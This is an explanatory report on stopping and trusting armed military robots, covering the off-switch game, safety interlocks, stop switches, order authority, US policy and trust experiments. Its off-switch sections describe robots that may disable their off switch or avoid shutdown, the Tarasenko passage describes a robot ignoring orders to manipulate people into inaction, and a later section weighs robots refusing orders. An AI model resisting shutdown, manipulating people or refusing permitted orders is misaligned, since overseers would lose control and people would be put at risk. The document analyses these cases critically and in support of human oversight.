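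Suppose the robot is considering a shot at a figure in a window. The shot is worth +10 with probability 0.7, if the figure is an enemy gunner, and −20 with probability 0.3, if he is not. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

A perfect judge would allow every good shot and stop every bad one, so deferring to such a person is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Now let the person make the wrong decision at a rate *e*, whether the shot is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

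0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

Acting at once is better only if 7 − 13*e* is less than 1, or *e* is above 6/13 (about 0.46). The robot should therefore defer even to someone who is wrong four times in ten.

Deferring is useful because the person's decision is evidence about whether the shot is good. A random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning, would provide no such evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfectly rational person, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

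| Robot's confidence that the shot is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Acting is better if the person errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 46% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 9.5% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% of the time |

The same soldier, wrong one time in ten, would be a useful check on the first robot but would hinder the other two. Bypassing him is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is 99% confident and wrong half the time would bypass the soldier just when his judgment would be most useful.

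Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, simulated robots that had to learn a person's preferences from 30 error-prone choices. In 1,000 runs, a robot that kept only its best guess never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to ask but becomes too inefficient to be useful.

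The figure of 46% also depends on the value given to the bad outcome. If the person in the window might be one of the squad, −20 is far too mild. At −200, acting at once is worth −53, and deferring is worth 7 − 67*e*. The robot should defer only if the human it defers to errs less than about 10% of the time, and otherwise hold its fire.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people are more likely to make mistakes when less is at stake. In their formula, a person allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a worse judge. With β at 10, the person would wrongly stop the good shot 27% of the time but wrongly allow the bad one, where more is at stake, only 12% of the time. Deferring to that person would be worth 4.4. A frightened soldier may not follow this pattern, because the decisions with the most at stake often allow the least time.

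If waiting for an answer reduces the payoff by *d*, deferring is worth 7 − 13*e* − *d*. With a person who errs 20% of the time, deferring is still better than acting as long as *d* is below 3.4. A longer wait may also improve the answer. Suppose each second of waiting reduces the payoff by one point, and a soldier errs 40% of the time with one second to decide, 10% with three seconds and 5% with five. Deferring is then worth 0.8, 2.7 and 1.35 respectively. Giving him one second is worse than not asking, and three seconds is the best of these choices. Benavoli and colleagues show that if waiting reduces the payoff at all, a robot that is completely certain will never defer, even to a perfect judge.

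Combat breaks several of the game's assumptions. One is that the robot and the person have the same goal, but an enemy may control the robot's software, or a broken turret motor may move its gun for no purpose. Another is that the person knows whether the shot is good, but a soldier behind a wall may know less than the robot's camera shows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game (2024)* shows that a robot with private information can have reason to avoid being switched off even if the person is rational and shares its goal. Basic measures that seem likely to help can make this problem worse.

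The original game also has a single round and a single person, who is the robot's only source of information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, collect the information and then decide for itself. In a squad, two people may give contradictory orders, and the person pressing the switch may be an enemy. The game can help a designer decide when a working robot should ask before it fires, but stopping a malfunctioning robot requires a mechanism that does not depend on the robot's reasoning.

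### Robots that steer people away from danger

Tarasenko (2010), in *The Inverse Task of the Reflexive Game Theory*, proposed that robots in groups of humans and robots should talk people out of risky actions and, if necessary, carry out those actions themselves. He built on Vladimir Lefebvre's reflexive game theory, which is meant to predict what members of a group will choose when they influence each other.

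The theory begins with a relationship graph, in which a line between every two members represents alliance or conflict. Each member urges the others towards some set of actions. The combined influence of two allies is the set of actions that both urge, which the algebra writes as multiplication. For two members in conflict, it is the set of actions that either urges, written as addition.

Each member's choice then follows from a decision equation,

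*x* = *Ax* + *Bx̄*.

Here *x* is the set of actions the member chooses, *x̄* is everything outside that set, and *A* and *B* depend on what the others urge. The equation has a solution only if *A* contains *B*. The choice must then include everything in *B* and nothing outside *A*. If *A* does not contain *B*, the member cannot decide, a state Tarasenko calls frustration.

In one of his examples, two children are thinking of climbing a tall tree or playing with a ball, and each has a robot babysitter. Child *a* is allied with robot *b*, child *c* is allied with robot *d*, and each pair is in conflict with the other. The graph is therefore *ab* + *cd*, and the equation for the first child is

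*a* = (*b* + *cd*)*a* + *cdā*,

so *A* is *b* + *cd* and *B* is *cd*. Suppose both robots urge the ball game. Whatever the second child urges, its overlap with the ball game is either the ball game or nothing, so *cd* cannot include climbing. *A* is then just the ball game. The first child will play ball or rest, and will not climb the tree.

Both robots have to take part. If the second robot urged both activities and the second child urged climbing, *cd* would be climbing, and the first child's choice would have to include it.

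Tarasenko also considers a group in which no safe influence exists. One of two mountaineers has fallen into a crevasse, and the other wants to make the dangerous climb down to him, although a rescue robot could go instead. All three begin as allies. In the theory, a group of only allies is uncontrollable, because every member chooses all the available actions whatever the others urge. The robot therefore changes its relationship with the fallen climber to conflict, for instance by no longer responding to his orders.

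For the climber who is still on his feet, *B* now contains both actions. His equation has a solution only if the robot and the fallen man together urge both actions. In that case he chooses both, including the dangerous descent. The robot cannot lead him to choose only the safe option, so it makes sure that it and the fallen man do not together urge both. The climber falls into frustration and does nothing, and the robot carries out the rescue.

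This solution would be alarming in an armed robot. A robot that suddenly ignores orders looks as if it has malfunctioned or come under enemy control, and a soldier who cannot decide what to do under fire may be killed. The plan also relies on the robot's own list of safe actions, which Tarasenko fills by applying Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Those laws forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, and it is hard to see how a weapon could follow them. The algebra is also open to doubt, since it implies that nobody could influence a squad of soldiers who are all allies.

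Tarasenko (2015), in *Socializing Autonomous Units with the Reflexive Game Theory and Resonate-and-Fire neurons*, later described the work on human-robot groups as theoretical modelling and said that how to implement the theory in real robots was still an open question. That paper covers robot-only groups and proposes a way for the robots to exchange the information used in the equations.

### Emotion and stress in the team

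*Emotionally Colorful Reflexive Games* (Tarasenko, 2011) applies the same algebra to moods, coding each as three digits that record whether a person feels pleasure, is aroused and feels in control. Relaxed is 101, docile is 100 and anxious is 010. In Tarasenko's example, a director has three advisers, one in each of these moods, who are allied with each other and in conflict with him. The docile and anxious moods have no 1 in the same position, so they cancel out, and the relaxed adviser's next mood depends entirely on how the director behaves, as does the docile adviser's. If the director acts relaxed, the equations make the anxious adviser relaxed as well.

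A squad leader might hope to calm his soldiers this way, but the example is invented. The same arithmetic implies that a docile person and a disdainful one in conflict would together relax a third person. This prediction would need to be tested by experiment before anyone relied on it.

*Fundamentals of Mathematical Theory of Emotional Robots* (Pensky and Chernikov, 2010) models how a robot's emotional experiences build up and fade. If each experience adds an amount *q*, and the robot keeps a share θ of its previous total each time, the total approaches *q*/(1 − θ). With θ at 0.9, the total never exceeds ten times the effect of one experience. Pensky wrote about living beings before turning to robots. He and Chernikov demonstrated their theory with a computer program.

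Models of stress usually treat it like an infection. *Stress Propagation in Human-Robot Teams Based on Computational Logic Model* (Shmerko, Yanushkevich and colleagues, 2022) models each person as either stressed or not. A stressed person can recover and then become stressed again. Stress passes only between people, but the robot can detect it and ask to continue the mission with someone else. In one example, three people form a chain and the robot works beside the middle one. The mission fails if two of the three are stressed.

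An invented example shows why spreading matters. If each person in a chain of three independently has a 20% chance of becoming stressed, two or more of them will be stressed in about 10% of missions. If every stressed person then has one 50% chance of passing the stress to each neighbour, this rises to 33%. A robot that kept the middle person from passing it on would reduce it to 23%. The model leaves out an infantry squad's main concern, that the robot's own behaviour might frighten people. Shmerko and colleagues took the test cases for their method from a standard collection of logic benchmarks, not from records of real teams.

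The closest thing to field evidence comes from rescue exercises in 2011. Kruijff (2012), in *How Could We Model Cohesiveness in Team Social Fabric in Human-Robot Teams*, reports on firefighters and scientists who explored a burning building and other mock disasters with a ground robot and a small drone. The teams recorded more than 12 hours of radio traffic, and software could correctly classify a speaker's stress from the sound of their voice 74% of the time. That would not be accurate enough for a robot to act on, because if speakers are stressed 20% of the time and the software is equally accurate for calm and stressed voices, 58% of its stress alarms would be false. The exercises did not test whether a model could predict how stress spreads. Kruijff wrote that no fully functional model of human-robot teams existed yet, least of all for teams under stress.

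### How distrust can become permanent

Kruijff also noticed that when the rescue robots did not make clear what they were doing and why, people became less willing to accept their autonomous behaviour. He expected people to trust the robots less as a result. These were early impressions from a small number of trials. If losing trust leads people to stop using a robot, the loss can become permanent, because they revise their trust only when they see what the robot does.

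Suppose a squad has heard bad stories about other robots and believes that one in ten unexplained turns of its own robot's turret will end in harm. It holds this belief as firmly as if it had seen one harmful turn and nine harmless ones. On a quiet road, 10% is above the stopping threshold, so the squad stops the robot at every unexplained turn. In fact, only one in 1,000 would end in harm. The squad will not discover this, because nobody can see what the robot would have done if allowed to continue. After 100 stops, the squad's estimate is still 10%. If the squad had watched 12 turns end harmlessly, its estimate would have fallen to one in 22, or 4.5%, and it would have begun to use the robot.

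This is the disuse loop, and it lasts longer than the opposite mistake. If the squad believed that one turn in 1,000 was dangerous when the real figure was one in ten, it would let the robot continue and would probably see the first harmful turn within seven turns. Experience corrects excessive trust, though perhaps only after someone has died, but a squad that distrusts the robot too much to let it continue never gets that experience. Similarly, in Kydd's model, when trust is low and the first round matters too much, both friendly and hostile players refuse to cooperate, so nobody learns who was friendly.

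Each stop can be right given what the squad believes. If a needless stop counts as a loss of 5 and a missed danger as a loss of 100, a squad that puts the chance of danger at one in 10 expects to lose 4.5 by stopping the robot and 10 by letting it continue. A squad leader who thinks only about the present turn will therefore stop it every time. But the real chance is one in 1,000, so stopping loses about 5 on average and continuing loses 0.1. The squad needs someone to consider what it could learn for later turns, and a way to learn it without endangering the two soldiers behind the wall.

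A large group makes the loop harder to escape. If eight soldiers can each stop the robot, and each independently does so at one in 20 harmless turns, at least one of them will stop it at about a third of harmless turns. The more nervous members therefore determine how much evidence everyone else sees.

If the gun and the turret have separate controls, the squad can lock the gun, let the turret keep moving, and watch what the robot does next at little risk. The robot can also record when it would have fired. A run of harmless turns would be evidence about the turret and its aiming software, though it could not reveal a fault in the firing circuit. Soldiers may still credit the lock for the robot's good behaviour, as Mayer and colleagues would expect, so they need to see the record of what the robot would have done.

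After a stop, a squad can also learn by finding out why the turret moved. If the record shows that it was following a real drone, the squad can count the turn as harmless and lower its estimate of the threat. If the record shows a fault, repairing it changes the robot, so earlier failures from that fault should count for much less. If the inspection finds nothing, the squad should not change its estimate. Counting every unexplained turn as harmless would restore trust quickly, but it would do so even for a robot with an undiscovered fault.

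## How an armed machine is stopped, and who may give the order

Suppose the robot in the village street opens fire towards the garden wall, and two seconds pass before anyone stops it. A machine gun firing 600 rounds a minute fires 20 rounds in that time. If the robot is also driving at 3 metres a second, it travels 6 metres before it begins to brake, and braking at 3 metres per second squared takes another 1.5 metres. If the turret is swinging at 30 degrees a second, the burst spreads over 60 degrees, with bullets about a metre apart at a distance of 20 metres.

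Much of such a delay is likely to come from the human operator. If a soldier needs 1.5 seconds to understand what is happening and press a switch, instantaneous electronics would save only the remaining half second, or five rounds. Designers therefore also need limits that are already in place when the fault occurs. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "prior control", which people exercise before a problem arises, from "realtime control", which they exercise while it is happening. People setting limits beforehand have more time to think than a person holding the switch, but they know less about the situation. The paper recommends making as many decisions as possible in advance and using realtime control for last-minute changes.

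### Locks, firing arcs and boundaries

A gun with separate arming and firing circuits can shoot only when both are closed. The arming circuit withdraws a steel pin that blocks the firing mechanism, and the firing circuit pulls the trigger. If a coding error sends a command to fire while the arming circuit is open, the gun does not fire. A spring should return the pin whenever the arming circuit loses power, so that a cut cable leaves the gun locked.

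Suppose each circuit has a one in 1,000 chance of closing by mistake during a mission. If the faults are independent, the chance that both close by mistake is one in a million. But if one in 100 of these faults affects both circuits, because they share a computer or a damp connector, the chance rises to about one in 100,000. The squad will also probably keep the gun armed throughout an assault, which leaves only one of the two circuits as protection.

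Some failures bypass both circuits. A worn part can keep a machine gun firing after the operator lets go of the trigger, until the ammunition runs out or someone breaks the belt. The robot's lock can stop it only by blocking the bolt or cutting off the ammunition. In some guns, a barrel hot from long firing can also ignite a round in the chamber with nobody touching the trigger. The best protection then is to keep the barrel pointed in a safe direction until it cools.

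A metal stop that keeps the turret from turning too far helps in both cases, and also when the turret moves without a command or the software picks the wrong target. If a robot leads a squad along a straight street and its gun can turn only 45 degrees to either side, the gun cannot point at the soldiers behind it. Alternatively, a switch on the turret ring can cut the firing circuit whenever the barrel enters a forbidden sector. Warships and bombers have long used such cut-outs to keep gunners from hitting their own masts and tails.

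This sector moves with the vehicle. When the robot turns a corner, its gun may be able to reach soldiers who were safe a moment earlier. Software can fix the sector to the map instead, but its accuracy then depends on how accurately the robot measures its heading. An error of 5 degrees moves the edge of the sector by almost 9 metres at 100 metres. Neither kind of limit protects a soldier who runs into the permitted sector. A limit that protected the two soldiers at the garden wall would also have prevented the squad from using its gun against an enemy on that side.

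Geographic limits make a machine stop, turn back or lock its gun at the edge of an area that the commander drew beforehand. They guard against navigation errors and software that follows a target too far. The machine has to react some distance before the line. It needs a margin of 8 metres if it moves at 3 metres a second, takes half a second to react and 1.5 metres to brake, and has a position error of up to 5 metres. An enemy can jam the satellite signal, or send false signals that make the machine cross the line without reacting. The limit also confines only the machine, and bullets from a heavy machine gun can travel several kilometres past the line. A time limit on permission to fire can back up the geographic limit when navigation fails, because it doesn't depend on position.

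### Stop switches and lost links

An emergency stop on the vehicle is typically a large red button wired straight to the power supply of the motors and the gun's lock. It can work even when the software has crashed and the radio has failed. However, somebody has to walk up to a malfunctioning robot to press it, close to the tracks and perhaps past the muzzle, and an enemy soldier who reaches the robot can press it too.

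Soldiers in army trials have asked for a radio stop, which works from a distance. It should have its own transmitter, receiver and battery. If its signal passes through the robot's main computer, the fault that makes the stop necessary may also block the signal. Walls, distance and jamming can also prevent a radio stop from working, as can a flat battery, which may go unnoticed until someone needs the switch.

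A designer can reverse the signal, so that the robot operates only while it keeps receiving permission. A watchdog timer restarts its countdown whenever a message arrives. If no message arrives before the countdown ends, because the link is broken or the transmitter is dead, for example, the timer puts the machine into its safe state. A second timer inside the robot can monitor the main computer and lock the gun if the program freezes and stops sending a regular pulse.

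The length of the countdown is a compromise between avoiding needless stops and limiting the rounds fired after the link fails. If the operator's handset sends ten messages a second and one in five is lost at random, a half-second timer would run out about nine times an hour, each time five in a row went missing. A one-second timer would need ten in a row, which would happen about once in 340 hours. With the longer setting, the gun could fire five more rounds if the link failed during firing. Real losses come in bursts, for instance when the robot drives behind a house, so needless stops would be more frequent than these figures.

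A watchdog timer runs out only when messages stop arriving, so it can miss a faulty program that keeps sending its pulse or a handset that keeps transmitting after its operator has lost consciousness. A switch that the operator has to hold down would cover the second case. The robot may also receive every message while the operator looks at a picture that froze ten seconds ago, so the return link needs its own timer. An enemy can keep the watchdog from running out by forging messages, or make it run out by jamming them. Separate timers for separate functions limit what he gains by jamming. For example, the gun could lock after one second while the tracks kept moving for ten, long enough to get the robot out of the street.

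### A simple controller behind a complex one

Software that has learned to drive from examples may handle rubble and ditches well, but nobody can check its response to every possible street. Runtime assurance leaves this software in control most of the time and adds two simpler programs. A monitor predicts where the machine will be a moment later, and if that position is too close to a limit, a backup controller takes over, which may do nothing except brake. Engineers need to verify the monitor, the backup and the switch between the controllers, but not the complex software. Automatic recovery systems in fighter aircraft work similarly.

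Suppose the robot must not drive into a line of soldiers. The monitor checks its path ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, so at 3 metres a second the robot may travel 0.9 metres before it starts to slow and another 1.5 metres while braking. With a position error of up to 1 metre, the backup must take control when the robot is 3.4 metres from the soldiers. A person who needed two seconds to make the robot start braking would have to act when it was 8.5 metres away.

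Runtime assurance protects against bad commands from the complex controller whatever their cause, including errors nobody anticipated. It doesn't protect against broken brakes, and it fails if the monitor relies on a sensor that cannot detect the soldiers. It also needs a limit that a simple program can check, such as a distance, a speed or a barrel angle. A simple program can't check "do not shoot your own side", because telling friend from enemy is one of the tasks that required complex software. Runtime assurance therefore protects a squad better against collisions than against mistaken identification. A simple program could still enforce a cruder rule, such as never firing within 5 degrees of a soldier's radio beacon, but that would not protect anyone whose beacon had failed.

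### When stopping is dangerous

All these measures put the machine into a safe state, which has to be one that the machine can maintain.

| Machine | Possible safe state | What it needs | Remaining danger to its own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | Halt with the gun locked | Brakes that hold without power | Obstructs the squad or falls into enemy hands |
| Boat | Engine idle with the weapon locked | Open water around it | Drifts into other vessels or the shore |
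| Multirotor drone | Hover, then land | Battery power and a clear landing place | Comes down on people |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circle, fly home or crash in an empty area | Fuel and working navigation | Carries a weapon over friendly troops |

Stopping a machine is easiest on land, but even there it is not always safe. A robot carrying a wounded soldier through enemy fire should not stop in the open just because it has lost its radio link. A robot that has driven onto somebody's leg has to move off it.

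A boat has no brakes, and with the engine off, a one-knot current carries it almost 2 kilometres in an hour. An anchor works only in shallow water, and holding position against the current requires the engine and navigation system, which may be faulty. In trials, drone boats have created danger by idling in the path of other vessels and by accelerating unexpectedly.

Cutting a machine's power is most dangerous when it is flying. Ignoring air resistance, a multirotor drone whose motors stop at 100 metres hits the ground 4.5 seconds later at about 160 kilometres an hour. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair because it has to keep moving to stay up. If it flies home whenever it loses the link to its operators, it may lead the enemy to them. Stopping the aircraft does not stop a missile it has already launched, unless the missile can receive an order to abort.

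The commander should therefore choose the safe state for each stage of a mission. On the approach march, the robot might halt and lock its gun. During the assault, it might lock its gun and reverse to the last covered position. Reversing requires working rear sensors, because without them the robot can run over soldiers behind it.

Leaving the safe state needs as much care as entering it. If the link returns after 30 seconds, the robot should not resume the burst it was firing, because soldiers may have moved into its line of fire. Under factory safety rules, releasing an emergency stop must not by itself restart a machine. A robot's gun needs the same rule, so that it fires again only after a new order to arm and a new order to fire.

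### Who may order a stop

The operator has the controls and the camera feed, but may be miles away or may be causing the danger. A soldier beside the robot can see the barrel and the people in front of it. The commander usually knows best what the squad would lose without the gun. Sending every stop through the commander lets him weigh that loss, but if a shout to the squad leader and a radio call to the operator add three seconds, the gun may fire 30 more rounds.

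Giving everyone a switch saves those seconds but lets the most nervous soldier disarm the squad. One compromise is to let anyone stop the gun at once but require both the commander and the operator to restart it. During an assault, a soldier's stop could also expire after ten seconds unless the commander confirmed it, so that one frightened or disloyal person could not keep the gun off for long. But a faulty gun would then restart if the commander was wounded or out of contact. On a quiet road, where the squad hardly needs the gun, the stop should not expire.

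It could make sense for the manufacturer to have a stop switch too, because it may be the first to discover a fault that affects every robot it has sold. But according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed in June 2026, requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. This protects a squad from losing its gun in a fight because of a company's decision, but it could delay the response to a fault that only the company knows about.

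Authority to stop a machine is of little use to someone who lacks the time and information to exercise it. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver then takes the blame for a design that gave him no real chance to intervene.

### Weapons tight, weapons free and the order to stop

Commanders can change the rules under which a robot may fire, which reduces the danger without stopping the robot. Armed forces use three settings, best known from air defence. Under weapons free, a unit may fire at any target it has not identified as friendly. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

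The first two settings differ in whether a robot may fire on someone who has not been identified. If a soldier's identification beacon is dead, a robot under weapons tight should leave him alone, while a robot under weapons free may shoot him. Weapons tight can also lead the robot to spare an enemy it fails to recognise, and it does not protect the soldier if the software confidently identifies him as hostile.

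Orders to stop need exact meanings. In American air defence, "cease fire" means a unit stops shooting but keeps tracking the target, and missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also calls for destroying missiles in flight if possible. It sounds much like "weapons hold", which is a standing rule about future shots. A robot that takes spoken commands would have to tell "hold fire" and "weapons hold" apart over the noise of a firefight.

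Soldiers confirm an order by repeating it and then reporting that they have carried it out. A machine should confirm an order to fire before acting on it, because one misheard word could kill somebody, but when ordered to stop, it should stop before confirming. The useful confirmation is a report from a sensor on the gun that the locking pin is in place. A message that the computer has received the order shows only that the radio and the computer are working.

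### Conflicting, late and unlawful orders

If the operator orders the robot to fire and a soldier beside it orders it to stop, the robot should stop, and the commander can settle the disagreement. A needless stop usually does less harm than firing on one's own side. Conflicting orders about movement are harder to settle by a fixed rule. If one person orders the robot to halt and another orders it off the road because a truck is approaching, neither order is clearly the cautious one, so the squad has to agree in advance whose order counts.

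An order to fire that was safe when sent can be dangerous if it arrives late. Suppose the operator orders fire on a window, the link fails, and the message arrives 20 seconds later, when the squad has already entered the house. Each order to fire should therefore carry the time the operator sent it and expire after a few seconds. An order to stop should not expire, because it is still needed even if it arrives late. Numbering the orders lets the machine reject any that an enemy has recorded and sent again, and prevents an old stop from locking the gun after the commander has cleared the fault.

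An order can come from the right person, on time, and still be unlawful. A soldier has a duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners. If machines obey every order, an officer with a handset can do alone what once required several soldiers to cooperate. This is a serious argument for letting a machine refuse. A machine's sensors might also detect something the commander is unaware of, for example that two of his own men have moved behind the garden wall. And if an enemy takes over the radio link, the machine's refusal may be the only remaining way to stop the gun from firing.

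The first argument against letting the robot refuse orders is that it would also refuse sound ones. Suppose one order in 1,000 would result in friendly fire, and the robot refuses 95% of those orders but also 2% of sound ones. In 100,000 orders, it would refuse 95 that would result in friendly fire and 1,998 sound ones, or about 21 sound orders for every friendly-fire incident prevented. If each incident does 100 units of harm and a needless refusal during covering fire does 40, the refusals would prevent 9,500 units of harm and cause almost 80,000. On a quiet road, where a needless refusal does 5 units of harm, the harm prevented and the harm caused would be about equal.

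Whether an attack is lawful is also harder to judge than where a beacon is. A man on the ground may be wounded and out of the fight, or he may be crawling towards a rifle. An enemy who learns what makes a robot hold its fire can carry a captured beacon or stay close to civilians. Van Diggelen and colleagues mention human shields as one way enemies exploit an opponent's moral standards.

Asking the operator to confirm an order does less harm than refusing it. The robot could hold its fire, warn him that two friendly beacons are in the way, and shoot if he repeats the order. If the delay from each needless question counts as a harm of 2, the total harm falls to about 4,000. The benefit then depends on whether operators take the warnings seriously when 21 of every 22 are false. If they cancel the order in half of the cases where the warning is correct, the robot prevents a harm of 4,750, only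 slightly more than the delays cause.

The Dutch study's principle for deciding which refusals to allow is that people should make all the moral decisions, while machines may carry out decisions people have already made. Deciding not to act can also be a moral decision, so a robot that weighed up an order and rejected it would break the principle. A robot would not break it by locking its gun when the barrel entered a sector forbidden by the commander, because the commander had already made that decision.

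The study contrasts a guided torpedo, which carries out a decision made at launch, with an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Cases between these two are unclear, and experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has to interpret its orders. A rule against firing near a beacon leaves little to interpret, as with the torpedo, but a rule against firing on prisoners requires the machine to classify people, much as the vessel classifies threats. The study also worked with military users to apply some of its methods to a search and rescue task for soldiers and robots. This design exercise can help establish which decisions soldiers want to keep, but not whether they could make them in time under fire.

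None of these arguments supports letting a robot refuse its own side's order to stop shooting. A machine may still need to interpret an order to stop moving. For example, an aircraft given that order should fly to a safe place and land, because obeying literally would make it crash.

### What American policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) both defines these weapons and sets American policy on stopping them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026 and requires a review every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest one available to the public.

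The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. If a broken wire makes the robot shoot two of its own squad, the engagement is clearly unintended. The classification is less clear if a squad leader orders fire on the wall because he believes the enemy is behind it, since he did intend to hit whoever was there.

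Under the directive, a weapon's design must have more protection if an unintended engagement or interference by outsiders could have worse consequences. The hardware and software must have appropriate safety features, cybersecurity and safeguards against tampering. Trained operators must have clear feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The directive also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

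The directive leaves much of the engineering open. It sets no maximum delay in seconds and does not prescribe a radio stop, separate firing circuits or a particular safe state. The deactivation procedures are for trained operators, so a rifleman walking beside the robot has a switch only if his service decides to give him one.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that people will monitor the weapon for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After later software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but the weapon must still meet the design requirements. A robot whose operator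 selects every target, like the one in the village, does not need the senior review.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Its recommended methods include runtime assurance, isolating critical code from the rest, and testing the paths that lead to failure. For a stop switch, testers might remove the antenna, freeze the main program and jam the link while the gun is firing on a range, then time how long it takes to stop firing. Even 300 successful stops in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the switch fails less than about 1% of the time under those conditions.

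The guidebook is advisory and excludes automated tasks in systems that people operate. Most of the armed ground robots in Ukraine would therefore fall largely outside it, as would SWORDS, whose gun moved when nobody wanted it to. The guidebook also says that the department's measures of how well people work with autonomous machines are not yet mature. Another guidebook from 2025, by CaTE, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that studies calibrated trust, addresses this more directly. It covers both the reliability of autonomous weapons that use machine learning and their operators' trust in them. Both matter for a stop switch, because a soldier who doubts that it works may run for cover instead of pressing it.

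It is unclear how well the department follows its own rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials from ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The ten projects were among more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

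In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire. He warned that foreign adversaries might cause such incidents by manipulating weapons that the United States had fielded in haste. A Senate committee has proposed a law with more detailed requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft would require ways to intervene in or end an engagement, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. Manual control would not help if the radio link had failed, so the machine would still need a safe state.

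The draft would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could show how often a turret swings towards friendly troops without firing. But the House committee's version is less specific and leaves more for the Pentagon to decide. The test office that would check the weapons also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

Military doctrine may come to depend more on people's ability to stop a machine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In it, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate the actions today. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If the change does come, a distracted or wounded operator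 will allow a gun to fire by failing to stop it, whereas a gun that needs a person's approval for each shot would not fire.

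## Laboratory experiments on gaining, losing and regaining trust

How quickly a soldier reaches for the stop switch depends partly on what he has seen the robot do before. Experimenters can control that history by having a robot fail in front of some people and work properly for others, or by having it apologize to some people and say nothing to others after the same fault. They can then compare how much each group trusts the machine.

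### A remote gun in the fire team

Ortiz, Fiorella and colleagues (2010), in *Teaming with a Robot*, compared fire teams that had their gunner beside them with teams whose gunner worked by remote control. They divided 144 US soldiers into 36 teams, each with three riflemen and a machine gunner. Half the soldiers were novices averaging about four months' service, and the other half averaged 28 months. The teams fired modified weapons at targets on a projection screen, which showed either a desert or a town. In the remote condition, the gunner sat in a separate room and used a camera to aim a gun on a motorised mount.

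After the missions in the town, the soldiers rated their team's communication, coordination, effort and other aspects of teamwork. Novices' average rating rose from 43.97 with the gunner present to 45.74 with the remote weapon, and experienced soldiers' rose from 39.33 to 40.99. Both rises were small, about a quarter and a fifth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. Trust in unmanned systems rose only among the novices, from 20.64 before the experiment to 21.50 after it. Among experienced soldiers it went from 18.75 to 18.38, a change that could easily be due to chance.

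Every team did the crewed missions first, so the soldiers had more practice together by the time they used the remote weapon. Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the better teamwork. Practice could also have hidden some harm from the gunner's absence. Nearly half of the novices' gain in trust had already appeared on a questionnaire they filled in after a crewed mission. The analysis also makes the results look more certain than they are, because it counted the 72 soldiers in each group as separate observations. They worked in 18 teams, and teammates who have just shared a good mission are likely to give similar ratings.

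The experiment also had little to do with fear of a machine. The same gunner fired the weapon in both conditions, and one item on the trust questionnaire measured confidence in the operator's ability to obey commands. The gun fired at a screen and never turned towards a teammate. At most, the results suggest that soldiers can accept having a gunner they know work from the next room.

### Breakdowns and recovery

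In a later experiment that included faults, 22 teams of two people recruited at a university carried out a simulated mission in the video game Minecraft with robotic combat vehicles and a human superior. The participants' trust in each other, in the superior and in the team as a whole stayed high throughout. Their trust in the vehicles was significantly lower when breakdowns held up the mission, and it recovered in phases without breakdowns.

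A commander who asked these people only whether they trusted their team would not have learned that they had lost trust in the vehicles. The recovery is encouraging, but it happened while the teams kept working with the vehicles, so the disuse loop never began. The vehicles also only stopped and needed repair, which gave nobody a reason to take cover from them.

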